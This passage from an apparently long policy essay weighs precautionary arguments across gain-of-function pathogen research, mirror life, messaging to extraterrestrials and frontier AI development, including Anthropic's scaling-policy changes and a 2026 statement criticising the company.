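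The use of ferrets makes this harder for both sides. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) explains that scientists have questioned how well ferret experiments reflect a virus's spread among people. If the match is poor, an escaped virus is less dangerous, but the experiment also reveals less about what wild viruses might do. A defender cannot assume a poor match when estimating the risk and a good one when describing the benefit. Fouchier partly anticipates this, saying that virologists can still learn from ferrets how viruses travel through the air, provided they check the results before applying them to humans. His reply supports the work's value as basic science better than its value as a warning system.

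Critics also ask whether researchers could get the benefits another way. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of medical research. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life must promise benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide. Lipsitch and Galvani think safer approaches would do more for surveillance and vaccine design. The code was meant to protect people taking part in experiments, who can at least refuse. It is hard to see why people whom an escaped virus would infect without their consent should have less protection.

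Safer methods weaken the case for dangerous experiments even if they are not quite as good. Suppose a programme of dangerous experiments would save 1,000 lives a year on average, and the same money spent on safer research would save 900. Only the extra 100 lives count in favour of accepting the danger. Supporters reply that some questions have no safe substitute, and Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports that infectious disease experts still fear being less prepared for outbreaks without the research. Supporters may be right about particular experiments, but their case would be more persuasive if they argued it one question at a time rather than for the field as a whole.

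Anyone who relies on safer alternatives should want them to continue. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers complained that this conflicted with the network's purpose. The restriction is not absurd, because collecting unknown viruses has its own dangers. But a government that stops scientists from both making new viruses in the laboratory and looking for them in wildlife has fewer ways to learn which ones to prepare for.

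### American policy since 2024

Until recently, American rules mostly required extra review. In 2024 the government combined its guidance on enhanced pathogens with older rules on "dual-use" research, which could help people do harm as well as good. On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaced this approach. NIH's *Implementation Update* (June 2025) explained how the agency would carry out the order. According to the terms quoted in the University of Maine's guidance to its researchers, NIH would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in places without adequate oversight, and would suspend the others at least until a new policy took effect.

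The new policy took more than 14 months to appear, and the suspensions remained in force after that. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's reprint of an article about scientists' reactions, reports that 40 projects are on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. While officials waited for a rule, nobody was gathering evidence about whether the tuberculosis work was dangerous, so the delay held up research and had hardly any option value.

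The U.S. government's policy of July 2026 lists seven outcomes that can make research prohibited, including greater harmfulness, easier spread, resistance to drugs or vaccines, the ability to infect new hosts and the return of an extinct pathogen. To be prohibited, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In Steel's terms this is the harm condition, and it is surprisingly easy to meet, since a surge of patients that impairs the health system or trade losses in an important farm product could be enough. A ban that supporters defend by pointing to pandemics may therefore also cover research whose worst result would be far milder.

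Work that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but does not meet the full definition of dangerous research, can still receive funding if a single independent board recommends it, which the board is supposed to decide within 90 days. Officials estimating an experiment's potential are to disregard results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. That makes the knowledge condition fairly strict, perhaps too strict for the worst outcomes. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the risk was only about 0.1% per laboratory-year, and they still thought the experiments unacceptable because so many people could die.

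The policy is also unclear about benefits, because it rules out this research in any circumstance while a footnote calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. According to the Huxiu article, scientists complain that they cannot easily judge beforehand whether an experiment breaks the rules, and an institution that gets it wrong can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is designed to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, says it could prove either too lax or too strict. It could be both, because cautious scientists may abandon harmless projects and a confident one may certify a dangerous experiment as safe.

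The ban doesn't cover privately funded experiments, though a virus is equally dangerous whoever funds the work. A critic could fairly call this inconsistent, but the government explains in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such work would need new legislation. An interagency group is to explore the options. In the meantime, institutions that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funds.

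Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed that month that projects NIH had already identified were still paused pending NIH's own requirements. Two other measures are better targeted, and neither would stop a scientist from pursuing a question merely because of the category it falls into. Starting in July 2027, NIH will require the scientists it funds to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow national screening rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's biosafety rules to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed in October, and NIH has not yet made a final decision.

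### Mirror life

The policy's list also covers mirror life, which does not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade the defences of people, animals and plants.

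In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had previously worked towards making one. The group thought the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away. The argument over restraint in bird flu research, by contrast, began after two laboratories had finished their experiments and written them up.

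Delaying the creation of mirror life also sacrifices much less than delaying gain-of-function research on flu. As far as anyone knows, no mirror microbes exist in nature, so nobody needs to make one to prepare for a natural outbreak. Few careers or companies depend on making mirror life yet. Researchers can meanwhile study individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce. A person could therefore consistently oppose all attempts to create mirror life while allowing some gain-of-function research on flu after review.

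The American policy does not draw this distinction. It counts the creation of mirror organisms as one more way of making a biological agent more harmful, and withholds federal money on the same terms. According to the article on Huxiu, no government has formally outlawed the work, and scientists disagree about a ban. One difficulty is deciding which research a ban should cover, because each advance with mirror-image molecules could bring a complete organism slightly closer. The 2024 appeal allows that evidence of safety may emerge, but researchers would have to find it without first building the organism.

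## When evidence cannot settle the risk: messages to extraterrestrials

Biologists can learn something about mirror life from single molecules, without making an organism. People who want to send messages to other civilisations have nothing comparable to study, because nobody has found another civilisation. If research is unlikely to show whether sending messages is dangerous, it is unclear what people who ask for a delay are waiting for.

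### From Arecibo to the 2015 statement

The Arecibo message of 1974 lasted three minutes and contained 1,679 bits. It was mostly a demonstration, but the radio astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle proposed a ban on any more. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, by the Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev, dates the next serious attempt to 25 years later. Between 1999 and 2003, Zaitsev and his colleagues used a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea to send three messages to 15 Sun-like stars. One included music played on a theremin. The first of the three used about a hundred times as much energy as the Arecibo message. The targets were roughly 33 to 70 light years away, so no reply could arrive before the 2060s.

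*Who Speaks for Earth?* (Shuch, 2015) observed that many institutions, businesses and individuals could by then obtain the equipment to send messages to extraterrestrials. In February 2015 a group of scientists and others, including Elon Musk and the science fiction author David Brin, published a statement against sending messages without "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion". They argued that nobody can predict whether another civilisation would be benign or hostile. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports that Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial signals, replied that he did not know what standard such a discussion could use to reach a decision.

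### Haqq-Misra's argument about waiting

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, develops a similar doubt into an argument. He writes the value of sending a message as

U = pM − C,

where p is the chance that another civilisation detects it, M is the expected value of that civilisation's response, and C is what the transmission costs. If M is negative, nobody should send anything. The argument then runs:

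1. Whether to send messages depends above all on whether contact would do more good than harm.
2. Nobody now knows whether it would.
3. Only the discovery of another civilisation could settle the matter.
4. A moratorium that people justify by the need to know more should last until they do.
5. So such a moratorium would last until a search succeeds, which may never happen.

A small change in the chance of bad contact can change the sign of M. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good contact is worth 10 and bad contact −100. If the chance of bad contact is 10%, M is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) = −1. If it is 8%, M is (0.92 × 10) − (0.08 × 100) = 1.2. We could not distinguish an 8% chance from a 10% one using telescope observations or historical studies.

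Haqq-Misra also offers a formal proof of the third premise, but it fails. He uses the halting problem, the problem of finding one method that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Haqq-Misra shows that the question about contact can be turned into a question about whether a certain program stops. But the same is true of many easy questions, such as whether 91 is a prime number. He would need to show the reverse, that anyone who could answer the question about contact could also solve the halting problem. His argument does not depend on the proof, and he tells readers who already find its conclusion obvious to skip it.

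The third premise is plausible without the proof, though research could still change p. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, cite estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy ranging from one (ours) to 10,000. Even with 10,000, the nearest would probably be about 2,500 light years away. If surveys of nearby planets found that life was rare, the sign of M would remain unknown but would matter less, and a cautious person could reasonably worry less.

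### Three assumptions about contact

Since evidence will not settle whether M is positive or negative, Haqq-Misra thinks any policy has to make an assumption about it. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that contact would be harmful on balance. "Assumed benevolence" assumes that it would be beneficial, and its supporters would start sending messages whenever the cost was acceptable. He proposes a third policy, "preliminary neutrality", which sets M to zero. Anyone willing to pay could send messages until either listening or sending succeeded, and all transmissions would then stop for a global discussion.

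That last rule is sensible if listening detects extraterrestrials first, but the discussion comes too late if first contact is a hostile response to a message. Haqq-Misra supports neutrality by pointing out that nobody has answered the messages that could have brought a response by now. This is weak evidence, since none of the four messages on Zaitsev's list could have brought a response by now.

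Some holders of precautionary malevolence want humanity to wait until it is "more evolved" before making contact. Haqq-Misra assumes that this would take hundreds or thousands of years, and asks why such people would search for signals if they don't intend to reply. One answer is that a discovery would be worth having anyway, and could also show them what they were preparing for. The physicist Stephen Hawking likewise thought humanity should develop further before contact. Cortellesi (2020) objects in *Reworking the SETI Paradox* that if people are not ready, a successful search would be a problem too. That objection is fair if the worry is that the news itself would shake society. If the worry is an attack, listening is safe, though after a discovery, everyone with a transmitter would know where to aim it.

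Haqq-Misra's question does not apply to people who want a moratorium only until the risk is better understood. They can search because a detection would give them the evidence they lack. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) cites a comparison in which all the searching done so far covers 1.6 cups of water out of the world's oceans, so the search has barely begun and may still succeed.

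A moratorium can also end without any discovery. Billingham and Benford want one that lasts until international debate produces a consensus, which people could reach without learning more about aliens. The Space Review doubts that humanity could agree on this or on much else, so a deadline and a voting rule would help. Delay might also improve humanity's defences, for example if people settled other worlds and no longer depended on one planet. But another civilisation would probably be much older than ours, so a few centuries of preparation might make no difference.

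So the argument defeats only a moratorium whose sole purpose is to wait for research to reveal what aliens are like, because that delay has little option value. Someone who wants time for consultation has a different reason, and should say what would count as enough consultation.

### Whether it is too late to hide

Many defenders of METI say that Earth's radio leakage has already revealed its presence. In *Hiding From Aliens Is No Longer An Option*, Dorminey reports that Douglas Vakoch, head of the non-profit METI International, thinks any interstellar civilisation has very likely picked up this leakage. Brin thinks it is far too weak to detect.

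Each is right about some transmissions. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilisation with Earth's present and near-future telescopes could detect Earth's technology. Mobile phone networks would be detectable from 4 light years away, slightly short of the nearest star. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) similarly gives a few light years at best for unintentional low-energy radio noise. NASA's transmissions to its spacecraft would be detectable from 65 light years away and planetary radar from 12,000. But radio waves travel at the speed of light, and people have used such radars for far less than 12,000 years, so the signals have not yet travelled nearly that far.

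A telescope's range grows with the square root of its collecting area, so detecting the phone networks from 100 light years would take about 625 times the area. Shostak says that leakage at that distance is between 100 and a million times too weak for today's searches to detect, and that human receivers improve about a hundredfold per century. At that rate, they could detect it in one to three centuries. He argues that any society able to threaten Earth would be at least that far ahead of us.

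Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare leakage with deliberate messages, assuming a receiver of one square kilometre.

| Transmission | Transmitter power | Range in light years |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier wave of one television station | 300 kW | 50 |
| American missile-warning radar | 100 kW | 60,000 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 800 kW | 200,000 |
| Arecibo radar, broad band | 800 kW | 4.5 |
| Evpatoria radar, narrow band | 100 kW | 20,000 |
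| Lone Signal, a messaging project | 10 kW | 1.5 |

The two Arecibo rows differ only in bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the dish spreads its power. A wider band can carry more information but makes the signal harder to pick out from the noise. Lone Signal's messages would fade out well before reaching the nearest star, which fits the report by Baum, who co-wrote the study, that they did not exceed the leakage. Billingham and Benford found that a telescope like Evpatoria's could read the slow version of Zaitsev's first message from only 3 light years away, but could detect the signal from 108 light years away by adding up its energy over four hours. An alien astronomer might therefore detect a message without being able to read it, and detection alone could reveal Earth's position.

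The radar signals reach farthest, but their beams are narrow. Haqq-Misra and colleagues liken them to pins in a pincushion, and Arecibo's radar transmitted for only one or two percent of the year. A given star may never have been in a beam's path. A long series of messages would target the same star repeatedly, so it could reveal Earth to somebody the radars had missed.

The leakage argument also undermines the case for sending anything. If other civilisations already know about Earth and have done nothing, a message is worthwhile only if it might change what they do, in which case it might also provoke a hostile civilisation.

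### Billingham and Benford's charge of inconsistency

Space scientists already take precautions against other unlikely dangers from beyond Earth. Billingham and Benford point out that NASA has an office for planetary protection, with rules for missions that bring back samples from other worlds, because nobody can say that the biological risk is zero. NASA quarantined the crew of Apollo 11 after it returned from the Moon. Scientists had agreed that nobody should answer a signal from another civilisation without international consultation, but no such rule covered people who transmit before anyone has found a signal. Billingham and Benford think consultation matters even more then, when there is no signal to learn from.

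Messages differ from returned samples in ways that weaken the comparison. A returned sample certainly reaches Earth, whereas a message may reach nobody. Scientists can also test a sample, so its quarantine can end once they have the results. NASA does bring samples back, so its example supports conditions on sending messages better than it supports the moratorium that Billingham and Benford want.

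Their comparison with replies is closer, since the act and the possible harm are the same. The main difference is that someone who replies knows that somebody is there, which makes a response far more likely. That could justify stricter rules after a detection, but it hardly justifies having none before, because consultation requires so little. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) compares consultation to preparing and debating an environmental impact statement.

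Zaitsev accuses opponents of messaging of a "double standard" because they fear a few messages but accept the powerful military radars that have run day and night in the United States and Russia since the 1960s. Cortellesi goes further and places messages on a continuum with everything else that makes Earth detectable, including city lights, industrial pollutants and the gases that living things produce. He suggests that anyone serious about hiding would have to worry about all of these.

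But restraint would sacrifice far more in some of these cases than in others, as it did with hormones in beef and in eggs. Radars warn of missiles and track asteroids that might hit Earth. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume that the benefits of ordinary radio outweigh any danger from aliens, and admit that they cannot prove it. If a message is not sent, its senders lose a project and the public loses some education and entertainment. A person can therefore accept the radars and oppose the messages without a double standard, provided they do not also claim that stopping the messages would keep Earth hidden.

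Zaitsev also argues that searching makes no sense if every civilisation listens and none transmits. Vakoch wants transmission as "an ongoing complement" to listening, according to National Geographic's *If it's too late for Earth to hide*. He has also suggested that older civilisations may leave the first move to younger ones. The argument for transmitting resembles Hare's test, since a listener who hopes that others will transmit seems to want an exemption for itself. But the listener could hold that a civilisation should transmit only once it could survive a bad response, a principle that makes no exception for any particular civilisation. It also puts the burden on older civilisations, which are better able to bear it. Even if no civilisation transmits deliberately, listeners may still find one by its stray signals or its pollution.

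### The unilateralist's curse

One willing sender is enough for a message to go out, even if most people who could send one decide against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which each of several parties can act alone and all of them want what is best for everyone. Their estimates of the benefit vary, and the party with the highest estimate acts. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overrated the prize.

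Suppose that a message would in fact be harmful and that ten groups could send it. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group sends it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or 65%. With twenty groups it is 88%. None of them has to be selfish or reckless.

The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty estimate of Earth's leakage, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%. The number of groups able to transmit depends on the message. Billingham and Benford put the cost of a beacon that could reach 1,000 light years at $1.2 billion to $6.8 billion, which few could pay. Many more could afford a faint signal like Lone Signal's, but it would hardly matter. The curse applies most strongly to anyone who can borrow an existing large radar.

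Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. If they cannot talk, each can estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it worse. A party that is the only one in favour has some reason to think its own estimate is too high. The parties can also keep their opinions but let the group decide, by following existing rules or taking a majority vote.

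In the example, a vote reduces the chance of sending the message by mistake to about one in 7,000, because at least six of the ten groups would have to make the same mistake. Real groups would share some of their errors, so a vote would reduce the risk by less.

It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a project is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among owners of suitable transmitters could therefore leave out many of the doubters, even though everyone on Earth would bear the consequences. This is a reason to hold a wider vote, though that would be much harder to organise.

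*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, objects that such remedies favour inaction. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that a general principle of conformity would further slow progress, and that people who want caution should argue from specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done badly in the past. They reply that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones, and that earlier societies already discouraged dissent so strongly that a little more boldness helped.

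The objection is a good one against applying the principle everywhere, but Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests where it should apply. He thinks institutions often catch individual errors, as when later trials weed out a drug that an optimistic researcher put forward, so the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where such checks are missing. METI has no such check, and nobody can recall a signal that has left Earth, whereas Semmelweis's colleagues could have gone back to their old habits if he had been wrong.

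The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a project. Suppose the message would be beneficial, and each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If sending it requires unanimity, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. The Space Review reports that the 2015 statement asked for a "worldwide consensus". If consensus means that nobody dissents, the same objection applies. A majority vote largely avoids both errors.

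### The rules in 2026

In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, first adopted principles for handling a detection. Work on rules for sending messages was more divisive. According to Centauri Dreams, Billingham and Michael Michaud resigned from the committee responsible after it dropped their wording on international consultations.

In June 2026, after a process that involved over 350 researchers, the International Academy of Astronautics issued the first major revision in more than 15 years of its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In its announcement, the academy (2026) reaffirmed that a decision to reply to another civilisation belongs to all of humanity. Under the declaration (2026), researchers should send no reply until consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative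 bodies have finished. The declaration leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. The principles are guidance, and the academy cannot enforce them on someone with a transmitter.

A footnote says that the declaration does not address messages sent before a confirmed detection, so the gap that Billingham and Benford complained of in 2011 remains. Cortellesi reports that John Gertz, a critic of METI, wants governments to fill it by prohibiting deliberate signals to other stars that are more powerful than a television broadcast. If the limit applied to transmitter power alone, it would miss the most detectable messages. Evpatoria's radar uses a third of the power of the television station in the table, yet its narrow-band signal has 400 times the range. A better limit would account for how tightly the dish focuses its beam and how narrow the signal's bandwidth is.

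The footnote also creates an odd incentive to send a message before confirming a signal. An astronomer who has confirmed a signal from a star is supposed to wait for the United Nations, but one with a promising, unconfirmed signal from the same star could send a message there at once without breaching the rule on replies.

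## Building what one calls dangerous: frontier AI

Several leaders of AI companies say that the technology they are building could be catastrophic, whereas people who send messages to other stars generally believe that doing so is safe. Four of Anthropic's co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement about extinction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that people often respond to such fears by asking why those who hold them are still building the technology.

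Warning and building do not contradict each other by themselves. Consider three claims that a company might make:

1. Frontier AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody should build it.
3. We should build it.

The first and third claims are compatible, since a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation may be fatal and still perform it. The second and third conflict. A company that made both would be asking for an exemption, and by Hare's test it would have to name a difference that would excuse a competitor too. Amodei avoids the conflict by rejecting the second claim, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

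Unlike the surgeon, who has the patient's consent, AI companies do not have the consent of everyone their models might harm. Even if their actions match their statements, they need to justify taking the risk on other people's behalf.

### The argument from replacement

The usual justification is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. If we do not build frontier AI, others will.
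2. If we build it carefully, a catastrophe is less likely than if we leave it to them.
3. We may do whatever makes a catastrophe less likely.
4. So we may build frontier AI, and building it is itself a precaution.

Amodei argues that a company that builds carefully and advocates rules for the whole industry could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he adds that refusing to build would deprive people of the benefits of AI or leave it to authoritarian powers.

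The first premise is plausible for any single company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader dropped out, others would reach the same point a little later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the September essay, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

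But the first premise is partly self-fulfilling, and an agreement among all the companies could make it false. Such an agreement may not be hopeless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Nate Soares, a prominent opponent of building superintelligence, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on this work has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it. That seems right, and it implies that a company relying on the first premise ought to be trying to make it false.

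The second premise depends on how a careful builder would reduce the danger. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers reward them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Safety frameworks are further evidence that good practices spread. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

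Less encouragingly, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a general loosening of safety commitments in July 2026. The report it drew on, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those grades support the claim that some builders are much less careful than others, but they also suggest that the example of more careful builders had done little to improve these three.

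A careful company also speeds up the race it joins. Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly but also accelerates the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the careful company, and that its research and example would cut this by a quarter, to 7.5%. Suppose too that the faster race leaves everyone less time for safety work, which multiplies the risk by some factor k. The company then makes the world safer only if

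7.5% × k < 10%,

which means that k must be below about 1.33. If the extra speed raises the risk by more than a third, the company does more harm than good, however careful it is. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed to estimate them usually work for the company.

They may also overestimate how careful they will remain. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition now pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging.

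Philosophers have long disputed the third premise. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Adding up the consequences seems to favour accepting. Williams replied that this ignores George's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what the other chemist would do. Many people share this intuition, though it is hard to say how much it should count when the alternative might be a catastrophe for everyone. In one respect, George also has a stronger case for taking the job than a leading AI company has for building frontier AI, because he would slow the research down.

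If all three premises hold, they support taking part in building frontier AI, but they support being first only if leading reduces the danger further. Amodei writes that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. By his account, a careful company could therefore let a rival pass it and still do some good.

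### Whether the argument would cover the other activities

If an argument justifies building frontier AI, it should also justify any other dangerous activity for which its premises are true. The most important factor is whether a careful party's action would replace a careless party's or add to it.

In pathogen research, a safer laboratory mostly adds to the total risk. If one laboratory has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, a second, much better one with a 0.01% chance raises the total to about 0.11%. The better laboratory would reduce the risk only if the worse one gave up its experiments, perhaps because somebody had already answered its question. The first premise is also weaker here, since few laboratories do the most dangerous work and governments can withhold funding. It fails altogether for mirror life, which hardly anyone is now trying to make.

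A careful message to extraterrestrials adds to the danger in the same way. It would not stop anyone else from transmitting, and its tactful wording would help little if a hostile civilisation could detect it but not read it.

Solar geoengineering fits the argument well. All countries share the cooling, so a country that wanted to put particles in the stratosphere would have less reason to do so if a competent international programme had already lowered the temperature. Someone who was sure that a reckless programme was about to begin could consistently support a careful one as a precaution. But no government has deployed the technology, and rogue deployment looks unlikely, so for now the argument supports preparing for a reckless programme more than it supports starting a careful one.

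A careful AI company may win customers and researchers from a careless one, and its techniques can spread, but the careless company can keep training its own models. The argument for building what one calls dangerous is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for METI or pathogens, though this doesn't show that it succeeds.

### Proceeding until a danger sign appears

Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Under this conditional stance, a developer proceeds until a danger sign appears, then stops. Companies often express it as a rule that a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards, and that its developer will delay if they are not ready. A commenter quotes this version in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's safety policy.

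A person with such a stance can allow an activity in January and oppose it in June without inconsistency, because the same rule gives both answers. Outsiders can check this only if the person names a measurable sign beforehand. The person must also act on the sign when it appears, and it must appear early enough to be useful. For a laboratory making a pandemic virus, the clearest sign that containment has failed is an infection outside the building, and by then it may be too late.

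"If we ever came to believe differently" meets few of these conditions. Only the company knows what it believes, and its beliefs may change more slowly than the evidence when a lot of money depends on them. A test result that the company had named in advance would be a better sign.

Companies may be tempted to ignore even good danger signs. Suppose a company that stops alone would lose 10 in business and influence, and values the resulting reduction in danger at 4. If it has promised to stop when the danger sign appears, keeping that promise while the others carry on leaves it 6 worse off. Everyone could see this when the company made the promise, so its rivals have reason to doubt it. If all the companies stopped together, each would lose only 2 and gain 20, leaving it 18 better off, but each would need to be sure that the others would stop.

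Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

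Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others did not, it would fall behind without making the world much safer. The new policy separates what the company does itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it requires regular risk reports with some external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who helped explain the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions said that it might remove key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The account acknowledges that people could easily get the impression of a firm promise.

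The change therefore did not breach the old policy, and the reasoning behind it is coherent. It follows almost directly from the argument from replacement, since if refraining alone achieves little, so does pausing alone. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and could have seen then that they might not pause. A company that accepts the argument from replacement always has a reason to abandon a promise to stop alone, and that reason becomes stronger as the race tightens. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, called the result a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

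Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks very substantial in so close a race.

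The delay weakens the claim that one company can achieve little by stopping alone. Anthropic evidently thought that six weeks would make its own next model safer, even if no rival waited. But outsiders cannot tell what would have made the delay longer, since the company decided when it began and how long it lasted. A longer pause would be harder. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be under a month.

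### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of inconsistency. The statement says that Anthropic warns that AI that can improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

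*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The Center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the coalition rare. It included safety researchers, critics of the industry and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that the members "disagree on almost everything". They can still agree on a charge of inconsistency because it does not specify which half of the conduct should change. People who want Anthropic to slow down can sign alongside people who think it should stop frightening people.

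The statement's most familiar complaint, that the company warns about a technology and builds it, proves little unless it answers the argument from replacement, that others would build the technology anyway. The word "first" in the statement matters more, because that argument supports taking part much better than it supports leading. Constantin reports a further charge, that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. A technology can be both profitable and dangerous, but a company that sells shares by promoting its lead will find it harder to give that lead up.

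The complaint about pledges is accurate, since Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because the company published and announced the new policy. The complaint about lobbying is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He also found it not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

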